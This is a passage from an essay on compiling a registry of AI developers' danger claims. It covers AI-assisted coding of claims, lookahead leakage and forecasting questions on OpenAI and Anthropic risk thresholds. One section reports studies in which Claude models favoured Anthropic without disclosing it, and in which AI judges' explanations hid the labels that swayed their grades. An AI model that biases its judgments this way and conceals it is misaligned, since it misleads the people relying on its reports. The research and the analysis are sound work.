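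A forum post about the same project, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, mentions transcripts of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast as an appealing source to analyze next. An analysis of those transcripts would be much closer to a registry of danger claims, because Patel often interviews the heads of AI companies.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) comes closest in purpose. It proposes "reliability tracking", in which AI would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements, sort a sample into facts, predictions and promises, score them, and show the ratings in people's web browsers. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, and suggests finance companies might pay for assessments of firms' statements. It also expects people with poor ratings might sue, and thinks a transparent method would probably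 help. Reliability tracking is still a proposal, so it has no error rates.

Forethought would score a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. That seems wrong for a registry, and leaving the claim unscored is safer. The verdict on Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code changes with how the forecast is read, so its average score would depend mostly on the weight given to each reading.

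Grading a claim is easier when there is an official text to compare it with, but danger claims rarely have one. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) checks Greek ministers' promises against the laws that parliament passed, and classifies each promise as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted.

### How much reading is left for people?

The Observatory's error rates give a rough idea of how much work a model could save. Of its 474 test passages, 101 were about risk. The model found about 98 of these and wrongly labelled about 22 of the other 373.

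If a model made errors at the same rates on the 20,000 staff posts, of which 500 contain a danger claim, it would find 485 of the claims and wrongly flag roughly 1,100 other posts. Only about 30% of the flagged posts would contain a claim, compared with the Observatory's 82%, because claims are rarer in this example. But people would have about 1,600 posts to read instead of 20,000, and no post would have to represent 50 others. The real error rates might be higher because staff posts are full of jokes and replies to other people.

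The compilers also need to estimate how many claims the model missed. Suppose they read 400 of the 18,400 unflagged posts, chosen at random, and find no claims. When a random sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.75%, or 138 missed claims, so the model's recall could be as low as 485/623, or 78%. Reading 1,600 unflagged posts without finding a claim would lower the limit to about 35 missed claims.

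### Invented and trimmed quotations

A model can invent a quotation or reword a real one. A student in the podcast study noticed that an early version of the system had changed some statements from the summaries. A simple program can catch both errors by searching the archived text for the quotation, ignoring only trivial differences such as line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. If it finds no match, it rejects the entry.

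Checking that a quotation appears in the source doesn't catch quotations that are accurate but too short. The words "taking over the entire internet" appear in Amodei's September essay, so they would pass, although they leave out "my worry" and "could be capable". The program should use the model's quotation only to locate the passage, then copy the full sentence and the sentences around it from the archive.

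When the source is a recording, a match shows only that the words are in the transcript. For episodes without an official transcript, Koçak and colleagues used a transcription service that reports 98% accuracy. At that rate, about 450 of the 22,500 words in a two-and-a-half-hour interview would be wrong, assuming 150 words a minute.

### Models that already know the outcome

The data used to train a model in late 2026 probably includes many articles about the Hugging Face break-in. If the compilers ask that model to find danger claims in a 2024 interview, it might pick out a remark that resembles the break-in and miss an equally serious warning that did not come true, which would raise the hit rate.

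*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) shows how knowledge of later events can leak into a model's answers. Sarkar and Vafa gave Meta's Llama 2 transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict the companies' risks for 2020. The model mentioned COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, although the disease didn't have that name until 2020. Telling the model not to use later information didn't eliminate the problem.

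Hiding names and dates wasn't reliable either, because language models could still identify 70% of the companies from the remaining text. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also notes that such masking has had mixed results. Removing names may work for human coders who don't follow AI, but the compilers shouldn't assume it works for models.

Even a little leaked knowledge can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, studied models that "forecast" events which have already happened. If leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, the squared error falls by a fraction

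*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would have given an event a 20% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.4², or 0.16. On this account, leakage matters most for outcomes that surprised people and got a lot of coverage, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Zhang and Stadie studied forecasts rather than the coding of old statements, but leakage probably affects coding too.

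The usual test for leakage compares a model's performance on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie showed that this test is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions that were settled after the models' cutoffs, and four still appeared to have leaks. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

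They recommend comparing the model with a similar one that can't have been trained on the outcomes. The compilers could do this by giving the same old documents to a model released before the events. Suppose the older model finds 60% of the claims that later came true and 60% of those that didn't, while the newer one finds 90% and 75%. The newer model misses fewer claims overall, but it finds those that came true at 1.2 times the rate of those that didn't, which suggests that training on the outcomes is affecting which claims it finds.

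The compilers should go by the older model's release date rather than its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that models sometimes have information from after the stated cutoff. The paper also reports that search engines leak later knowledge. A search for "wuhan", restricted to results from before December 2018, gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. A compiler who uses a search engine to look for old warnings could have the same problem before a model reads any of them.

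A model that writes resolution criteria after the event may also fit them to what happened. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. They estimated that more than 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Similarly, a model might turn a vague 2024 warning about loss of control into a test of whether AI agents will break into a company that hosts models. The warning would then count as a hit, although the speaker never predicted such a break-in.

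The best protection is to code claims before their windows close, when no model can know the outcome. The compilers could also save a copy of a current open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers. If they find a 2026 interview in 2030, the saved model could code it without any information about the intervening years.

### Should Claude code Anthropic's claims?

A developer's own model has a conflict of interest, and some evidence suggests that this affects its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, mentioning that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely disclosed this bias. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

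In another test, closer to a coder's work, they asked AI agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Many of the biases in the study were small, and the researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't show that Claude is worse than its competitors.

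The direction in which such a bias would skew a registry is unclear. A model that favoured Anthropic might code a vague warning as a correct prediction, which would make the company look far-sighted. It might equally classify an embarrassing prediction as only an employee's opinion.

Reading the models' explanations is unlikely to reveal the bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured texts labelled as recent or as written by a human, but their explanations typically never mentioned those labels, and rarely did so more than 2% of the time. A better check is to replace "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" throughout a passage and see whether the model codes it differently. This should work for an obscure staff post, but probably not for a famous essay that the model can recognise.

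The compilers should also use models from several developers, and no model should see the others' answers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how information about earlier evaluations affects AI judges. The researchers tested an explicit warning against this influence in one case, and it didn't help. In the podcast study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 saw the other two models' answers and made the final decision at every step, even for statements by OpenAI's chief executive. This arrangement matters less in a study of arguments than it would in a registry that grades companies.

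If three models each miscode 10% of statements, the majority will be wrong on 2.8% when their mistakes are independent and 10% when they are identical. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same news, so they probably share many errors, especially those that arise because the training data includes the outcome. High agreement between models, by kappa or any other measure, therefore can't replace a sample coded by people. The compilers should publish each model's error rate on that sample separately for each developer's claims, which would show whether Claude codes Anthropic's claims more leniently than the other models do.

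## Can forecasting questions settle developers' claims?

Every entry in a registry needs a test written before the outcome is clear. For some of the best-known danger claims, members of the public have already written one on forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Manifold, where one user turns a prediction into a question and others estimate how likely each answer is.

Whoever writes a forecasting question sets a deadline and resolution criteria, and a resolver later applies the criteria and announces the answer. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and its staff usually resolve the questions. Manifold is a market that uses play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.64 amounts to a forecast of 64%. The person who wrote a Manifold question normally resolves it.

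The site dates each question, so the compilers of a registry don't have to prove when the test was written. The criteria are public, and people who have bet on the answer look hard for loopholes. Dated forecasts also let people check their memory against a record. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, felt that in earlier years she had underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its usefulness, but she had no clear predictions to check. For 2025 she did, and she had made the opposite mistake, being somewhat too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

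A platform also records what other people expected, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Suppose a developer issues ten warnings and six come true. If forecasters gave the warnings an average chance of 30%, they expected three to come true, so the developer probably knew something they didn't. If the average was 80%, they expected eight, and the developer did worse than they expected. Forecasters have usually read the warning, so this comparison may understate how much they learned from it.

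### Three questions about Amodei's forecasts

In a 2024 interview, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Amodei how soon AI might reach various levels of danger. Amodei thought models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" anywhere from 2025 to 2028. Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates ...* set the deadline at the end of 2025. The answer would be yes if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had "sufficiently met this condition", and no otherwise.

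That deadline covers only one of the four years in Amodei's forecast. Even if his forecast were certain to be right, with each year equally likely, the question would still have a three-in-four chance of resolving no at the end of 2025. A no should therefore lower the odds of his forecast, relative to the view that models won't manage it before 2029, by only a quarter. Four questions, one for the end of each year, would have tested the whole forecast.

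The choice of judges is a worse problem. Amodei could have settled the question in his own favour with a remark on a podcast. But if a government institute had shown a model copying itself across the internet, the answer would have stayed "no" until one of the named companies agreed. Those companies don't include Google DeepMind. One trader said Amodei's power to decide was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

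Manifold's question *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* is based on Amodei's warning to the US Senate about biological weapons. He testified on 25 July 2023 that he saw a "substantial risk" that the systems expected in "two to three years" could "fill in all the missing pieces" for large-scale attacks, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. His window therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

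The question's author described the claim as covering three years but rounded the deadline up to the end of 2026. If a model first gained the ability in October 2026, the question would resolve yes even though Amodei's window had closed in July. The question also omits Amodei's words "substantial risk". He could have meant a chance well below 50%, so a no would be weak evidence against his claim.

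Other parts of the question are better. An unreleased model counts if internal experiments demonstrate the ability. A high-level plan without the important details doesn't count. A commenter doubted that a company would announce such a result and expected at most a vague statement about a "concerning" capacity. The author replied that a vague statement wouldn't be enough, but an announcement of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge probably would. The author considered this roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or a "High" rating from OpenAI.

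By July 2025 both companies had applied those labels to a model, in each case as a precaution. Yet the question was still open on Manifold in October 2025, at 64% with 20 traders, and is due to close at the end of December 2026. Traders had to guess how the question's author would treat a precautionary label as well as what AI could do, so the 64% reflects more than their view of the danger.

Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that within two or three years, a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. Manifold's *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"* was to be resolved by a poll at the end of 2025, in which users would have a week to vote on whether "AGI as smart as a 'generally educated human'" existed.

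Amodei's sentence was about how a model comes across in conversation, and it didn't mention AGI. One Manifold user asked in the comments whether the poll would include Amodei's actual claim. Another thought the answer should be no as long as most people could do some simple text-based tasks that the best models couldn't. By that standard, a model could pass for an educated person in conversation and still fail. The published rules also didn't stop traders from voting for the answer they had bet on.

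The price fell from 57% in February 2025, according to Manifold, to 7% that December, although AI models improved throughout those ten months. The approaching deadline explains some of the fall, but traders were also forecasting how other users would interpret "AGI". A much better test of Amodei's claim would be to have people chat for an hour with either a model or an educated person and then guess which it was.

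### The AI 2025 survey

Statements made in interviews are hard to turn into forecasting questions because people speak loosely. The danger levels in a developer's safety policy are already written down, and the AI 2025 survey used them. AI Digest, a project of the forecasting group Sage, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents.

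The participants were not a cross-section of opinion. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Four of the questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at the time rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. One area was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a higher rating than o1-preview's by the end of 2025. The ratings were "pre-mitigation", meaning they described the model without its safeguards.

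| Area | o1-preview's rating | Rating needed for a yes | Median forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |

The survey's organisers give different starting ratings for CBRN and cybersecurity. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) puts CBRN at Low and cybersecurity at Medium, while Epoch AI puts CBRN at Medium and cybersecurity at Low. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms Epoch AI's ratings. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN and Low for autonomy and cybersecurity, and called this "identical" to its ratings for o1-preview.

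The organisers probably swapped two labels in their write-up, since the questions fit the correct ratings. But if cybersecurity had started at Medium, the answer to that question would already have been yes before anyone made a forecast. The compilers of a registry should store the document that establishes the starting point, because even the people who wrote the questions can misremember it.

Two of the verdicts were easy to reach. Eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI rated a new model, o3-mini, Medium for autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published that February, gave the company's research agent the first Medium rating for cybersecurity.

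The CBRN question was much harder to resolve. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. It kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category but moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of areas for further research. It also abolished the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, reported no model at High. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous because the category had changed.

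In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI decided to treat it as High for biological and chemical weapons, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It used almost the same words about GPT-5. When the survey's organisers published their final verdicts, the answer to the CBRN question had become yes.

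There is a good case for that verdict. The old High level covered models that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat, and the new one covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Dropping the nuclear category hardly matters, since a model could have been rated High for biology alone under the old rules. But OpenAI no longer published the pre-mitigation scores that the question referred to, and "we are treating this as High" is a weaker claim than "this is High". I think a yes is defensible as a verdict on what OpenAI reported, but not on what the model could do.

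That one decision has a large effect on how good the forecasters look. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so lower is better. For the median forecasts on the three questions with a verdict, it is

((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the organisers had annulled the CBRN question, as they first intended, the median forecasts would have scored 0.14 on the other two, which is much better than guessing.

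Eli Lifland, who made these decisions, had also answered the survey. He explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolution and chose the scoring method. That was a sensible precaution, but a registry should use a resolver who hasn't made forecasts.

Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their low CBRN forecasts. Many underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk because doing so would bring the company more scrutiny. A forecast about a developer's report therefore depends on both what the model can do and whether the developer would report it. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is capable enough to warrant the higher rating, and a 60% chance that OpenAI would report it if so, should forecast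 30%.

### How OpenAI removed the persuasion question

Persuasion in the old framework meant a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. The question would resolve yes only if OpenAI rated a model High on persuasion. In February 2025, the few forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which copied the original survey's questions, put the chance at 52%.

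Two months later, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including being measurable and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The survey's organisers had no rule for a category that disappeared, so they annulled the question.

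OpenAI had given some warning of the change in its February report on the research agent, where it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion because real influence operations depend on how people distribute and personalise content as well as on how convincing it is. That argument is reasonable, and there is no evidence that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid a High rating. But a developer that controls the scale can change it in ways that make any forecasting question about it unanswerable.

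If developers tended to drop categories in which their models were about to do badly, the results would be skewed. Suppose forecasters write ten questions, each about whether a developer will report a High rating in a different category, and five would resolve yes. If the developer drops three of those five categories and no others, three questions are annulled and two of the remaining seven resolve yes, so the rate falls from 50% to 29%. Registry compilers should therefore publish how many of each developer's claims were annulled and who caused each annulment.

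### Questions that survive a change of policy

Some question writers had already avoided this. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the definitions in OpenAI's framework as it stood on 19 December 2023, so OpenAI's later revision didn't affect the question, and persuasion is still a possible answer. The question's creator decides which threshold was reached first and must be at least 90% confident. A model from any developer counts, released or not.

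Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system ...* uses version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety levels to define ASL-3. If Anthropic announced a policy that would prevent it from disclosing the result, the question's author would annul the question a year later. The answer depends on when the model finished training, not on when Anthropic announced its level. This distinction is useful for a registry because otherwise a developer could turn a hit into a miss by reporting it after the deadline.

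Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* relied mostly on its creator's personal judgement. But the creator promised to adopt any later clarification by Anthropic, rather than pin the question to one version of the definition, and to wait for Anthropic's own assessment if the answer wasn't obvious. This left the hard cases, where an outside judge is most useful, to the developer.

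| Question | Definition | Who decides | If there is no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey on OpenAI's ratings | OpenAI's scorecard, with no rule for a new version | Survey organiser, from OpenAI's reports | No rule |
| First High threshold reached | OpenAI's text of 19 December 2023 | Question author, if at least 90% confident | "None known" wins in January 2030 |
| First ASL-3 model | Anthropic's version 1.0 | Anthropic, by public disclosure | Annulled a year after Anthropic announces a policy of secrecy |
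| Dangerous ASL-3 model by end of 2025 | Anthropic's, with later clarifications | Question author, who waits for Anthropic in hard cases | No explicit rule |

If a question resolves to "none known" by default when information is missing, a developer's silence counts as evidence that the danger never arrived. Annulment avoids that, but the ASL-3 rule applies only if Anthropic announces that it will stop disclosing, and a company could stop without saying so. A better rule for a registry would be to annul a claim if nobody has published relevant evidence within, say, six months of the deadline.

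Strict wording can also exclude more than intended. Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* resolves yes only if the company asserts this "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". On a literal reading, Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 wouldn't count. The question's author presumably wanted to exclude vague hints, but the wording also excludes statements from a careful company that admits it isn't sure.

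### When the developer confirms its own claim

OpenAI made a danger claim in an official report in February 2025, writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross this threshold in the near future. Five months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as having crossed it. A registry that counted this as a correct forecast would be relying on OpenAI for the forecast, the threshold, the tests and the announcement of the result.

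This is circular resolution, and it can occur without dishonesty. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who acknowledged that the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". If he was correct, OpenAI was right to apply the label before it had proof, but the label then can't be used as evidence that the model would enable such harm.

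A High label is still some evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. The label commits OpenAI to safeguards that cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so the company has a reason not to apply it casually. The strength of this evidence depends on how often OpenAI would label a model that lacks the ability. If it labels 90% of the models that have the ability and, out of caution, 60% of those that don't, a label multiplies the odds that a model has it by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An independent test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones multiplies the odds by 8 when it flags a model. If the initial probability is 30%, the label alone raises it to 39%, and a positive test alone raises it to 77%.

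Even an accurate label would confirm only that a model has an ability, not that anyone has been harmed. The compilers could split what sounds like one warning into up to three entries: that OpenAI will rate a model High, that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that someone will carry out an attack with a model's help. The CBRN question alone can settle only the claim about the rating.

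A registry should mark hits that are supported only by the developer's word, so that users can exclude them. If a registry has 12 hits and 28 misses, and 7 of the hits are of this kind, the hit rate is 30% (12/40) with them and 15% (5/33) without them. Misses should get the same mark if the only evidence is the developer's word that its model failed the test.

Forecasting questions can depend less on a developer's opinion of its model by asking what the developer does. The Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. The question opened on 30 September 2023, less than two weeks after Anthropic published its first safety policy, and 52 people made forecasts. It resolved no for all three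 companies on 13 January 2025.

A pause is easier to observe than a model's ability, though a company could pause a model without telling anyone. If the question resolves no, the models may not have been dangerous enough, the companies' tests may have missed a danger, or the companies may have found one and carried on with extra safeguards. Only the last would reflect badly on the companies' promises, and none of the three would refute a warning about future models. The compilers could use a no to judge a conditional promise, such as "we will pause if a model crosses this threshold", but only with separate evidence that a model crossed it.

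### Small crowds and neglected questions

Forecasting questions often record the expectations of only a few people. The Manifold question on ASL-3 training had 13 traders, and the one on OpenAI's thresholds had 47. In February 2025, each Metaculus copy of the survey's questions had between 7 and 15 forecasters. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Medium rating for cybersecurity at 85%, compared with the survey's median of 60%. The Metaculus figure is later, so the forecasters may have had more information, but there were only eight of them, so one or two newcomers can also change the figure a lot.

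Forecasters also stop updating. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) showed a 40% chance of a High rating on CBRN from nine forecasters, with a range from 25% to 65%. A year later, more than six months after the deadline, the forecast was 10% and Metaculus had not resolved the question. The survey's organisers had long since resolved an identically worded question as yes. Metaculus had also left the persuasion question unresolved, at 15%, although it had resolved the one on autonomy.

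Most forecasters had probably stopped paying attention, so a compiler who copied that 10% into a registry might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had surprised almost everyone. The registry should record the date of each forecast and how many people made it, and ideally use a forecast from soon after the claim. For a claim with a long window, it could add a second forecast from halfway through.

Forecasts are a useful measure of expectations only if the forecasters had the right facts. The survey's organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 35%, and learned only later that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. The wrong starting point may explain part of the gap.

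Finally, question writers pick statements that others will want to bet on. All three Amodei questions concern spectacular possibilities: AI that spreads by itself, biological weapons, and a machine as clever as an educated person. None is based on a reassurance. A list of claims drawn from forecasting platforms would therefore have the same bias towards striking statements as one drawn from newspapers. The compilers should choose claims by their own sampling rules before looking for matching questions.

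### When to adopt a platform's verdict

A registry should adopt a platform's verdict if the question covers the same event and window as the claim, its author fixed the criteria in advance, and the evidence comes from someone other than the speaker. The compilers should save the question's text on the day they link it to an entry, since authors can edit their criteria. One ASL-3 question's author reserved the right to do so.

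None of the three questions about Amodei qualifies. The compilers can still write their own test in advance for his forecast that models might replicate and survive in the wild, because its window runs until the end of 2028. They could record a hit if an outside evaluator shows that a model can copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, obtain the computing power it needs, and keep running for a month while people try to stop it. They could record a miss only if evaluators with access to the strongest models test for this near the deadline and find that none can do it. The month is a guess at what Amodei meant by "survive", so the compilers should ask him.

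The testimony on biological weapons is harder to settle because its window closed in July 2026. Any criteria the compilers write now would be retrospective, however well they fitted Amodei's words, but the Manifold author wrote criteria well before the window closed. The best option is probably to keep that author's description of the ability, change the deadline to 25 July 2026, and require evidence from outside the companies. A study published after July would count if the model it tested existed by the deadline. Changing the deadline gives the compilers very little room to choose the result, because Amodei's words determine the date.

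The compilers can use the survey's verdicts on cybersecurity and autonomy to settle claims about what OpenAI would report, but claims about what the models can do need a different test. For CBRN, the compilers should record both the "yes" verdict and the organisers' earlier plan to call the question ambiguous, so that users can see how close the decision was. The persuasion question can't settle any claims, but outside researchers could still test a claim that AI will become dangerously persuasive by running experiments using OpenAI's 2023 definition, regardless of what OpenAI now tracks.

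Most claims in a registry will have no matching forecasting question. The compilers can post their own resolution criteria on a platform as soon as they record a claim, and name an outsider to resolve the question. This would give them an independent timestamp, critics with a reason to find loopholes while they can still be fixed, and at least a rough record of what people expected.
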